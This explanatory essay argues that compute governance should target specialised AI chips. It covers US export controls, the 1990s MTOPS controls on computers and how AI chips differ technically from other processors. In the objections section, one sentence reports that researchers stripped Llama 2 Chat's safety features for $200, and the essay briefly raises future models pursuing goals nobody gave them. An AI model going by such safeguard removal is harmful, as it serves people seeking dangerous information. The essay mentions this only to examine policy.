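# Why compute governance should target specialised AI chips rather than all computing hardware

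## Computing hardware and the ways governments control it

Compute governance is the use of policy on computing hardware to influence who develops artificial intelligence (AI) and under what rules. "Compute" means processing power or the machines that supply it. The best-known example is the US export controls, in force since October 2022, that aim to keep the most capable AI processors away from China and some other countries. Governments also subsidise domestic chip production and computing time for researchers outside the big technology companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts those subsidies as early compute policy too.

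Regulators focus on hardware because it is easier to control than the other inputs to AI development, data and algorithms. Anyone with a network connection can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model, but chips are physical objects that come from a handful of factories and have to be shipped. Processors are in so many products, however, that a rule about hardware has to specify which hardware it covers. A narrow rule could miss the machines that matter for advanced AI, while hospital servers and games consoles could fall under controls meant for strategic goods if the rule is too broad.

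### The hardware

Today's AI models are very large collections of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the weights a little each time. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of the size of a training run.

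According to an August 2023 article from AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the risks of AI, training GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A single H100 running continuously at full speed would need some 3 × 10⁸ seconds, or nine and a half years, to repeat this training. A thousand of them would need about three and a half days, optimistically assuming that splitting up the task takes no extra time. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the developers of GPT-4, a later model, used tens of thousands of AI chips.

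Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it. But AI Safety Fundamentals points out that a service with millions of users runs many copies, which together can easily use more compute than training did. This matters when drafting rules because largely the same chips do both jobs, and a seller usually cannot tell which one the buyer intends.

A central processing unit (CPU), such as AMD's EPYC for servers, is a general-purpose processor that works quickly through varied instructions and runs operating systems, databases and web browsers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is less versatile but has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers built GPUs to draw images, but neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, also need this kind of arithmetic. Sastry and colleagues trace the deep learning era, which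 began around 2010–2012, to the first use of GPUs for training.

GPUs have since split into consumer and data-centre lines. A gaming card, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, is a graphics processor for consumers, though it can also run AI workloads. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a data-centre processor designed for AI calculations. Examples include the H100 and Google's TPU, which was not derived from graphics hardware. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" for high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI, while AI Safety Fundamentals uses the term for "cutting-edge" specialised ones. Both definitions are precise enough for a policy argument but not for classifying chips at customs, because what counts as high-end changes every year or two. The US rules rely mainly on numerical performance thresholds.

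Memory and interconnect matter nearly as much as the processor. An AI chip can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory in vertical stacks, right beside the processor. A big training run spreads one task over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. If the interconnect, meaning the links within and between servers, is too slow, expensive processors sit idle.

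All of this sits in a data centre, together with a good deal of equipment that has nothing specifically to do with AI.

| Component | Job in an AI data centre | Where else people use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, with their HBM | Nearly all the arithmetic of training and inference | Scientific supercomputers |
| Host CPUs | Start jobs, prepare data and feed the AI chips | Every server and personal computer |
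| Ordinary memory | Holds programs and data for the host CPUs | Every computer and phone |
| Storage drives | Keep training data and saved copies of the model | Banks, hospitals, video libraries |
| Network switches and cables | Carry data between servers | Any data centre or office |
| Transformers, batteries, generators | Supply steady power | Factories, hospitals |
| Chillers, pumps, fans | Remove heat | Office blocks, cold stores |

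"All computing hardware" covers at least the top five rows of the table, plus phones, laptops, consoles and cars outside the data centre. Power and cooling equipment is not computing hardware, but a rule about whole data centres would cover it.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number. AI chips and HBM fall under 3A090, and computers that contain AI chips mostly fall under 4A090. Most ordinary consumer goods are not on the list, and exporters can generally ship them without permission.

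Whether the sale of a listed item needs a licence also depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell a large batch of H100 servers to a data-centre company in Brazil. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), licence requirements for such chips applied to about 40 countries, and Brazil was not among them. They also applied anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, in Macau or in another country under a US arms embargo (the rules call the embargoed countries "Country Group D:5"). So the sale could go ahead without a licence if the buyer was Brazilian, but not if it was the subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

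On 19 November 2026 the answer changed. With *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries that need a licence, on the ground that chips sent there run a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to someone else. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The same rule created a control on use: wherever the data centre stands, the seller needs a licence if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. (Anyone who looks up the text will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence"; an executive order changed the term.)

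The control on use addresses a basic limit of export law, which governs the movement of items. A company in Shanghai can rent time on chips in São Paulo without taking delivery of anything. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

American law governs a sale from Taiwan to Brazil because of the foreign direct product rule, which BIS sets out in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A chip made abroad comes under US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as design tools, or if it comes from a plant where even one piece of essential equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the product of such technology or software. The H100 is an easy case because Nvidia designs it in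 the United States and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, but the rule can also cover a chip from a designer with no American connection.

For advanced computing, the rule now applies to destinations worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this scope in November 2026. But the rule covers only chips, computers and related items that match particular entries on the control list, so an ordinary CPU made in the same factory on the same machines falls outside it. A chip that does come under US jurisdiction may still not need a licence.

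When an exporter does apply, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the applicant overcomes that default. Under a presumption of approval, the default is to grant it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a default. The presumption for the same product can depend on who receives it. As of June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, applied a presumption of approval to HBM shipped to China if the recipient was, for example, a Korean company's local plant, and a presumption of denial if the recipient was Chinese.

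In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and of chips with similar or lower performance. Under its strict conditions, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from gaining remote access. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies seeking the same chips for data centres outside China.

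BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Much of the effect of a presumption of denial therefore comes from discouraging companies from applying, so counts of refused licences will understate that effect.

A licence exception lets exporters ship a controlled item without applying for a licence, as long as the shipment meets set conditions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule kept an exception for the manufacture of advanced chips and removed two others, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. Both of the removed exceptions belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn.

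### What the controls are for, and what they could cover

Export control is only one way to govern AI through hardware. Sastry and colleagues distinguish three capacities that a government or group of governments can gain from compute.

Visibility is the ability to track and assess who is developing and using advanced AI. A regulator could estimate a developer's capabilities from public information about its hardware, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips.

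Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Subsidising computing time for safety research or for universities is a mild form of allocation. The AI Diffusion Rule would have been a strong form. For most countries, it set a limit on the total computing power that exporters could send there between 2025 and 2027.

Enforcement is the ability to make people comply with rules about AI. The proposals here would build it into the hardware, for example through physical limits on how many chips can link up, or a mechanism that lets several parties jointly block a risky training run. The authors disagree about which of these ideas, if any, would be desirable, and say that some still need fundamental research.

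The US controls mainly allocate chips, but they also give the government some visibility, since an exporter seeking a licence for an H200 must list the remote users from China and several other countries. How much hardware a government needs to cover depends partly on what it wants to achieve. For instance, a limit on links between chips concerns the interconnect, while a register requires hardware that an inspector can count and identify.

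Governments have four broad options. One is to leave hardware alone and regulate what AI systems can do or what people do with them. Some of this regulation is necessary in any case because, as Sastry and colleagues concede, specialised models that need little compute can also be dangerous. At the other extreme, a rule could cover all computing hardware, which would leave no gaps between types of chip but would apply to practically every business and household.

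A government could also regulate whole data centres, or the networking equipment inside them. AI Safety Fundamentals thought this might be politically easier than overseeing every AI chip, since a few large companies own much of the capacity, but in 2023 they found hardly any research on whether it would work. The new American control on use borrows from this approach, because whether the chips need a licence depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies to certain customers.

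The remaining option is to cover only AI chips. Sastry and colleagues make this the first of their proposed guardrails, and they would also exempt small-scale AI computing. US policy comes closest to this option, but its control list also includes HBM sold separately and some chipmaking machines. A country that could buy those freely would be much nearer to making its own AI chips.

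## Deciding how much hardware a rule should cover

The case for covering AI chips and leaving other hardware alone comes down to four steps. Sastry and colleagues supply most of the material, though they do not number it like this:

1. The gravest risks from AI come from models that developers train or run on a very large scale.
2. Working on that scale takes AI chips by the thousand.
3. AI chips are few, and officials can count them and tell them apart from other processors.
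4. A rule on AI chips therefore reaches the source of the gravest risks and spares almost all other computing.

The first three are claims about how AI happens to work at present, and any of them could stop being true.

### From large-scale AI to AI chips

There is good evidence that more compute makes models more capable. Researchers have measured "scaling laws", in which a model's error on its training task falls as a power law in the compute used to train it, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Developers have accordingly used more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023, growing 350 million-fold in total.

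It is harder to show that the most capable models are also the most dangerous. The concern is that future models could design new pathogens, write computer viruses that spread across the internet, or pursue goals that nobody gave them. Scaling laws predict a model's error on its training task, but particular skills can appear suddenly and unpredictably, though some researchers attribute the suddenness to how the tests are scored. Training compute therefore does not measure danger, but it is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine closely.

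Better chips explain only part of how developers reached this scale. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, so it grew by a factor of between about 35 and 90 over thirteen years. Most of the remaining growth came from buying more chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and they assume that an H100 achieves 30% of its peak speed in practice. On those figures, the training would take about 78 days on 10,000 H100s and 21 years on 100.

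The argument is weaker when applied to the use of finished models, since a malicious user needs only one copy, and a few dozen chips may be enough to run it.

### Which properties set AI chips apart

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good means of governing AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people. Comparing AI chips with hardware in general is more useful for deciding how much hardware a rule should cover, and in that comparison the four properties do not all favour the same scope.

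Detectability means that outsiders can notice large-scale AI work. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud division had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A site like that needs permits, a large grid connection and cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images unless the owner pays to hide it underground.

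Satellite images can reveal a large AI data centre by its size, but a data centre full of ordinary web servers can be just as big, and most large data centres house general-purpose machines. A regulator could use the images to list candidates, then narrow the list using records of AI chip sales. A rule on all hardware would start with the same list but offer no way to narrow it, and would add phones, laptops and office servers that nobody can spot from outside.

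Excludability is the ability to keep someone from using something. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others by unplugging it or cutting its network connection, and nobody else can use its capacity while one customer is using it. The US government had no such means when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s.

A seller can refuse to supply a laptop just as it can refuse to supply an H100, but refusing the laptop achieves much less. A developer who cannot get 10,000 AI chips has few alternatives, whereas someone who cannot buy a laptop from one shop will go to another. To keep people from getting ordinary computers, a government would have to control practically every seller of electronics.

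Chips are quantifiable because regulators can count them and compare their speed, memory and links to other chips. A regulator who knows how many H100s a company has can estimate how long the company would need to train a model of a given size. Regulators could also add up the specifications of phones and database servers, but they would learn little about what AI the owners could train, because most of these machines could not work together efficiently on one model.

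The chip supply chain is concentrated at several points, and not all of them are specific to AI. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with the more advanced manufacturing processes (10 nanometres and below), and Samsung had the rest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to make the most advanced chips. The processors in good phones and laptops also depend on these companies.

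High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and HBM in one unit, are bottlenecks that mainly serve AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM, by value, and more than 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's version of advanced packaging. They accounted for only about 12% of advanced logic production, which includes the processors themselves.

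Nvidia's market share depends on which chips are counted. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Epoch AI, which counts all AI chips, puts its share at about half of the units sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. A rule that covered only Nvidia's products could miss up to a third of that capacity.

A government that mainly wants to detect large-scale computing could rely on a register of big data centres of every kind. To deny someone computing capacity, it has to restrict hardware that has few substitutes, which means AI chips and the parts that go into them.

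### Narrow by count, wide by value

The first guardrail that Sastry and colleagues propose excludes non-AI compute, such as CPUs, phones and consoles, based on the type of chip. It also excludes small-scale AI compute based on quantity, which would spare a university laboratory with a few dozen H100s. They argue for both exclusions because many of the worst side effects of compute governance, such as surveillance of private computing, arise mainly if officials can reach everybody's machines.

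They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order as an example of a rule for industrial-scale compute. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports only on computing clusters that were in a single data centre, connected by fast links, and capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers who buy enough compute to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues say that much compute costs at least $100 million, but the calculation in their footnote is for a model of GPT-4's size, at about $5.60 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million, which strengthens their point that consumers and university laboratories do not work on this scale.

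A rule on AI chips would cover only a small fraction of all chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They define high-end chips as those made with 7-nanometre processes or better.

Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* allows a rough update. One leading manufacturer has secured about 800,000 silicon wafers for its main AI chip in 2026. At about 20 chips per wafer, that makes 16 million chips, and since the company has roughly 80% of the market, Deloitte puts the total at up to 20 million. The whole industry sold about 1.05 trillion chips in 2025, so the share of AI chips is about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Deloitte prints it as 0.2%, which must be a slip, because that would mean two billion AI chips. The corrected share is about eight times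 the share in 2022, although the methods differ and Deloitte compares AI chips for 2026 with a total for 2025.

These fractions are less impressive than they look. The average chip in Deloitte's total sold for 74 cents, so most of the trillion must be cheap parts that nobody would consider putting under export control. The comparison with other high-end chips is more relevant, since those are the products a badly drawn rule might catch by mistake. AI's share of high-end chips depends heavily on whether one counts chips or the silicon used to make them. AI chips are very large, so a small number of them uses up a lot of a factory's output. This helps explain how they could be less than 1% of high-end chips by count in 2022 and yet take about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

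Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in close to $500 billion in 2026, about half of the semiconductor industry's revenue, which works out at about $25,000 a chip. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports a projection that annual sales of semiconductors for AI data centres, including memory and simpler parts, could reach $1.2 trillion by 2028.

A rule that covers few chips should create limited paperwork, because few companies make AI chips and few customers buy them by the thousand. But it could affect a very large amount of sales revenue. If the rule applies only to certain destinations, only sales to those destinations are at risk. The actual losses would have to be measured, and the "1 in 50,000" figure is no reason to assume they will be small.

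A rule can also affect products it does not mention. Deloitte reports that demand for AI memory has caused a shortage of ordinary consumer memory, whose price roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025. Since the same companies make both, a control that cut sales of AI chips would presumably ease the shortage a little, and a rush to buy before a control took effect would make it worse. Deloitte thinks a fall in demand for AI chips would hardly affect most chip factories, because these chips take up so little of their capacity. Some makers of packaging, memory, power and communications chips would be noticeably affected.

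### When the United States controlled all fast computers

The United States has already tried a much broader rule. In the 1990s it controlled exports of computers according to their speed, because fast computers help with simulating nuclear explosions, designing weapons and managing a battlefield. Exporters needed a licence for any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whatever kind of processor it contained.

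Deciding how much hardware a rule should cover was fairly simple while supercomputers were rare. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, recounts that there were once only a few such machines, almost all from American firms, and that they ran at little more than 100 MTOPS. In 1992 the Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 MTOPS, but it did not stay there for long.

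| Date | Licence threshold for countries such as China and Russia, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures for 1992 and 1994 are from McLoughlin and Fergusson. GAO, the audit office of Congress, confirms the 1996 and August 2000 thresholds in *Export Controls* (2000) and the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in *Export Controls* (2002). The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which was thirty to sixty times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

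The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a rule from the agency that later became BIS, raised the limits "to reflect continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". According to GAO, officials set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 MTOPS of the eight-processor computers that the industry expected to be widely available early in 2001. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one with 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn.

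The new limit had little to do with danger. The law required the President to tell Congress about all potential military uses of computers up to that limit. GAO found 172 military applications in a government-sponsored study, 47 of which ran on computers between the previous civilian threshold of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. The President's report mentioned 22. The practice had not improved much by 2006, when GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* again concluded that the White House had not fully met the legal requirements.

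Officials understandably followed the market when setting the threshold, since requiring licences for computers on sale everywhere would have been pointless. But this meant the threshold was no longer based on the point at which a computer became dangerous, only on what the government could still hope to control.

The broad rule also took up enforcement staff's time. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite January 2002 testimony that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers in China. By then, some of those computers were too slow for the export controls to cover.

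Meanwhile, buyers could get round the limit by linking ordinary machines. Clusters of readily available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the threshold was 28,000, and one of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a country subject to that threshold. GAO called the system of controlling individual machines "ineffective". However, officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory said such clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

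MTOPS was also a flawed measure because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data travelled between processor and memory or between machines. A delivered system's performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

In April 2006 the government replaced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had treated cheap off-the-shelf systems as equivalent to special-order supercomputers. It had also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary PC processors had acquired for multimedia, and this overstated their scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

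APP = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Here R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and w is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical of high-end supercomputers. The threshold was 0.75, so a machine with vector processors crossed it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while one with non-vector processors had to reach 2.5 trillion.

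The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted "much more targeted control" of the machines that mattered most, and expected fewer licence applications and less trouble for people with personal computers. It also considered the clusters of ordinary machines China had already built, and set the threshold to release systems of that class from control. The new threshold also became outdated. The government raised it again in 2016, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

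The old rule covered only computers above a set speed, but ordinary computers eventually became that fast. A speed limit for AI chips faces the same problem, because gaming cards and CPUs can approach them in performance. This history is therefore good evidence against controlling hardware by general speed, and some evidence that any numerical threshold needs frequent revision. It is not evidence that a narrow rule will work. In the 1990s, people got around the limit on individual machines by joining slower ones into clusters, and they can try the same with weaker AI processors.

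The 2006 revision shows that a rule can rely less on a numerical threshold by distinguishing between kinds of computing, but the distinction has to match the risk. BIS chose 64-bit arithmetic because it was concerned with scientific and weapons simulations. It dropped operations on shorter numbers from its formula as a distraction, including the 16-bit operations that a rule on AI chips has to count.

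### Objections of principle

People object to a rule on AI chips for different reasons, and some of those reasons would count even more heavily against a rule on all hardware.

One objection to the claim that the gravest risks come from large-scale AI is that small models can be dangerous too. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what large general models such as GPT-4 take. At the speed and price that Sastry and colleagues assume for the H100, 100 chips could do this in 39 days for about half a million dollars. A successor that helped to identify new pathogens might not need much more computation. Biden's executive order addressed this risk by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold.

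Adapting a finished model is cheaper still. Researchers spent $200 and used a single GPU to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released for public download. The modified model then answered the vast majority of requests for harmful information.

Sastry and colleagues suggest separate policies for such models. They also suggest using the compute that governments can control to build defences against the AI that they cannot control. The second idea is sensible, but it is a weak reply because a defence may arrive too late or not work.

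The possible danger from small models does not justify covering more hardware. To stop someone with one GPU, a government would have to license almost every capable computer in private hands and still find out which owners intended harm. If small models turn out to be the main danger, hardware is the wrong place to intervene. Llama 2 is also a less clear example than it seems, because Meta had first trained it on a large scale. Meta's release of the weights made the cheap modification possible, and a condition on that release would have addressed the problem more directly than any rule about chips.

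The second claim in the argument, that large-scale AI requires thousands of AI chips, is open to the objection that algorithms improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of performance. Each dollar also buys more operations. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a fixed capability halved every year, the job that took 10,000 H100s would take about 310 after five years, in the same 78 days. Each unit of computing power would also cost between a quarter and a sixth as much. Better methods of training across several sites could also let developers spread the work over smaller data centres, which are harder to notice.

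But the leading models improve too. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the few developers with the most chips will have the most capable ones. Sastry and colleagues therefore say the answer depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. If a government wants to stay ahead of a rival, it may not care that the rival can now build the best model of five years ago. If it fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, it matters a great deal that hundreds of organisations can afford what only three or four could before. For this second purpose, a rule on AI chips mainly delays the spread of the capability, and its value depends on what people do during the delay.

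This makes the problem harder than the one officials faced in the 1990s. Then, ordinary computers were getting faster, and the government kept raising its threshold to stay above them. With AI, ordinary hardware gets faster while the compute needed for any given capability falls. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare consumer products may let through machines that are now powerful enough for the dangerous task. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists at least once a year. That would catch the problem earlier, but it would not help much if consumer products could already perform the dangerous task, because no rule based on hardware could then separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones.

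AI chips may also not stay few and easy to trace. A country that cannot buy them has a stronger reason to make its own or to use larger numbers of weaker ones. This would be very hard, but success would create a second supply chain that the first one's regulators could not control. The rule could therefore reduce the concentration of supply that makes it feasible. A control on all computing hardware would presumably hasten this, since it would give many more industries a reason to look for other suppliers. But a narrow control does not remove the incentive, and still being able to buy laptops may make little difference to a country determined to have advanced AI.

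Critics also say that hardware control concentrates power. Governments could use it for surveillance, large companies could use it to keep out competitors, and hackers could take over a mechanism that lets officials switch off chips remotely. Sastry and colleagues take these risks seriously, and their first answer is to keep the scope narrow. This is a good answer to the privacy concern, because a rule that makes cloud companies identify only direct buyers of very large amounts of AI compute hardly affects anybody's personal computing.

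Limiting the rule to specialised AI chips is a much less convincing answer to the worry about power. If advanced AI becomes as important as the case for regulating it assumes, whoever decides who gets the chips will have a great deal of power, even if the rule exempts phones. Limits on the regulator could help. Proposals include laws that restrict what officials may demand, public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts. Another proposal is to use hardware controls only against harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards. These safeguards depend on the institutions that enforce them, so the objection seems a fair reason to expect more from a hardware rule before adopting it.

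Finally, one can accept that large-scale AI is the problem and still doubt that governments should regulate chips rather than models or their uses. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

Such a threshold applies to the finished model whatever hardware the developer used, so nobody has to decide whether a particular processor is an AI chip. It doesn't affect scientists who use AI chips for other work, and a developer who trained a huge model on gaming cards would still have to comply. But like thresholds for chips, it becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because training a model with a given capability will eventually take fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

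Its main limitation is that it depends on the developer's cooperation or on a court that can compel the developer to cooperate. The Act binds companies that put models on the European market, so European officials cannot use it against a foreign military laboratory that never offers its model there. Export controls on AI chips exist largely for such cases, where the government cannot regulate the developer and can only deny it chips.

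Regulators enforcing rules on use will not find every user, because people can pass on or steal copies of a model. Some models could also do damage inside the company that made them, before there are any customers to regulate. Sastry and colleagues compare this with chemical weapons, where governments control some ingredients as well as the weapons. They expect rules on deployment to be part of any system for regulating the most advanced AI, but do not think such rules would be enough against the most severe risks.

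For developers within a government's jurisdiction, the two approaches can support each other. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H100s take about 39 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 500 H100s take more than two years. An official who knows how many AI chips a company has can therefore check whether its statement about training compute is plausible. If a company with 10,000 chips reports that it has trained nothing above the threshold, the official has a reason to ask what the chips were used for.

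## Telling AI chips apart by what they can do

An official who checks a company's reports against its AI chips has to know which of the company's processors are AI chips. Performance is one way to tell, because AI chips are much better than other processors at a few jobs that neural networks need.

### Why neural networks are mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer starts with a list of inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and produces a list of outputs. To get the first output, the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products:

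y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + … + w₁ₙxₙ

The other outputs use the same inputs, each with its own row of weights. The rows form a grid of numbers, or matrix, so calculating all the outputs means multiplying this matrix by the list of inputs. The computer then applies a simple function to each output, for example turning negative numbers into zero, and the results become the inputs of the next layer.

A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the layer needs 200 million operations, compared with about 10,000 for the simple function. Developers also process many lists of inputs together, such as one for each word in a batch of documents. The inputs then form a matrix too, so the computer multiplies two matrices. Training takes about three times as many operations, because working out how to change the weights requires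 two more matrix multiplications per layer.

The outputs of a neural network layer don't depend on each other, so thousands of circuits can calculate them at the same time. *AI Chips* (2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the calculations as "identical, predictable, independent". A CPU, by contrast, uses much of its silicon for work in which the next step often depends on the result of the last one.

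### How an AI chip is built for this work

An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies single numbers or short lists, while a matrix unit multiplies two small matrices in one instruction. Nvidia's first matrix units, which the company calls Tensor Cores, multiplied 4 × 4 matrices, according to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture*. Each of the 16 entries in the result is the sum of four products, so one step replaces 64 separate multiplications.

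The H100 has 528 matrix units. Before the chip's launch, Nvidia (2022) estimated that it would perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second with these units and 120 trillion without them, roughly an eightfold difference. The H100 is called a graphics processor mainly because it descends from earlier graphics chips, and only two of its 66 clusters of cores can run graphics programs.

AI chips also reduce the work in each calculation by using short numbers, mostly 16 bits or fewer. One of the H100's 8-bit formats has one bit for the sign, four for the power of two and three for the digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only eight values (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on), so 1.3 becomes 1.25. Neural networks tolerate such rounding because each output adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel. The chip keeps the running total in a longer format, and Nvidia's software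 switches between 8 and 16 bits from layer to layer to preserve accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed and doubles the speed.

Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. Four bits allow only 16 values, so each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. This brings the total to 4.5 bits per number, which is consistent with Nvidia's claim that 8-bit numbers need about 1.8 times as much memory. Nvidia also claims accuracy is often within about 1% of the accuracy with 8-bit numbers.

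Even HBM is slow compared with the matrix units. The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while its HBM delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it moves. Matrix multiplication makes this possible because the chip can use each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. In the best case, the chip reads both matrices once and writes the result once, moving 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits each. That is n/3 operations per byte, so the matrices need about 900 rows and columns for an H100 to run at full speed. If the same chip had memory as slow as a server CPU's, at about 0.5 trillion bytes per second, the matrices would need nearly 6,000 rows and columns.

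Finally, AI chips need fast links, because a large model does not fit on one chip. Nvidia's link, NVLink, gives each H100 a total bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times as much as PCIe, the standard connection inside servers and PCs. The H100 usually comes in servers of four or eight. Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell Ultra chips in one rack, with 20 terabytes of memory in total. Larger clusters join many such servers or racks through a slower network. Figures from Epoch AI imply that 15–20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from networking equipment.

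### What the datasheets say

Advertised chip speeds often can't be compared directly. Nvidia's product page for its top gaming card, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). For the H100, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. Someone comparing the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the gaming card is the faster AI processor.

Both figures are speeds with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. It works only if the developer has set many of the weights to zero in a suitable pattern. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet, the speeds without sparsity, which engineers call "dense" speeds, are half as high. This gives the 989 trillion used above.

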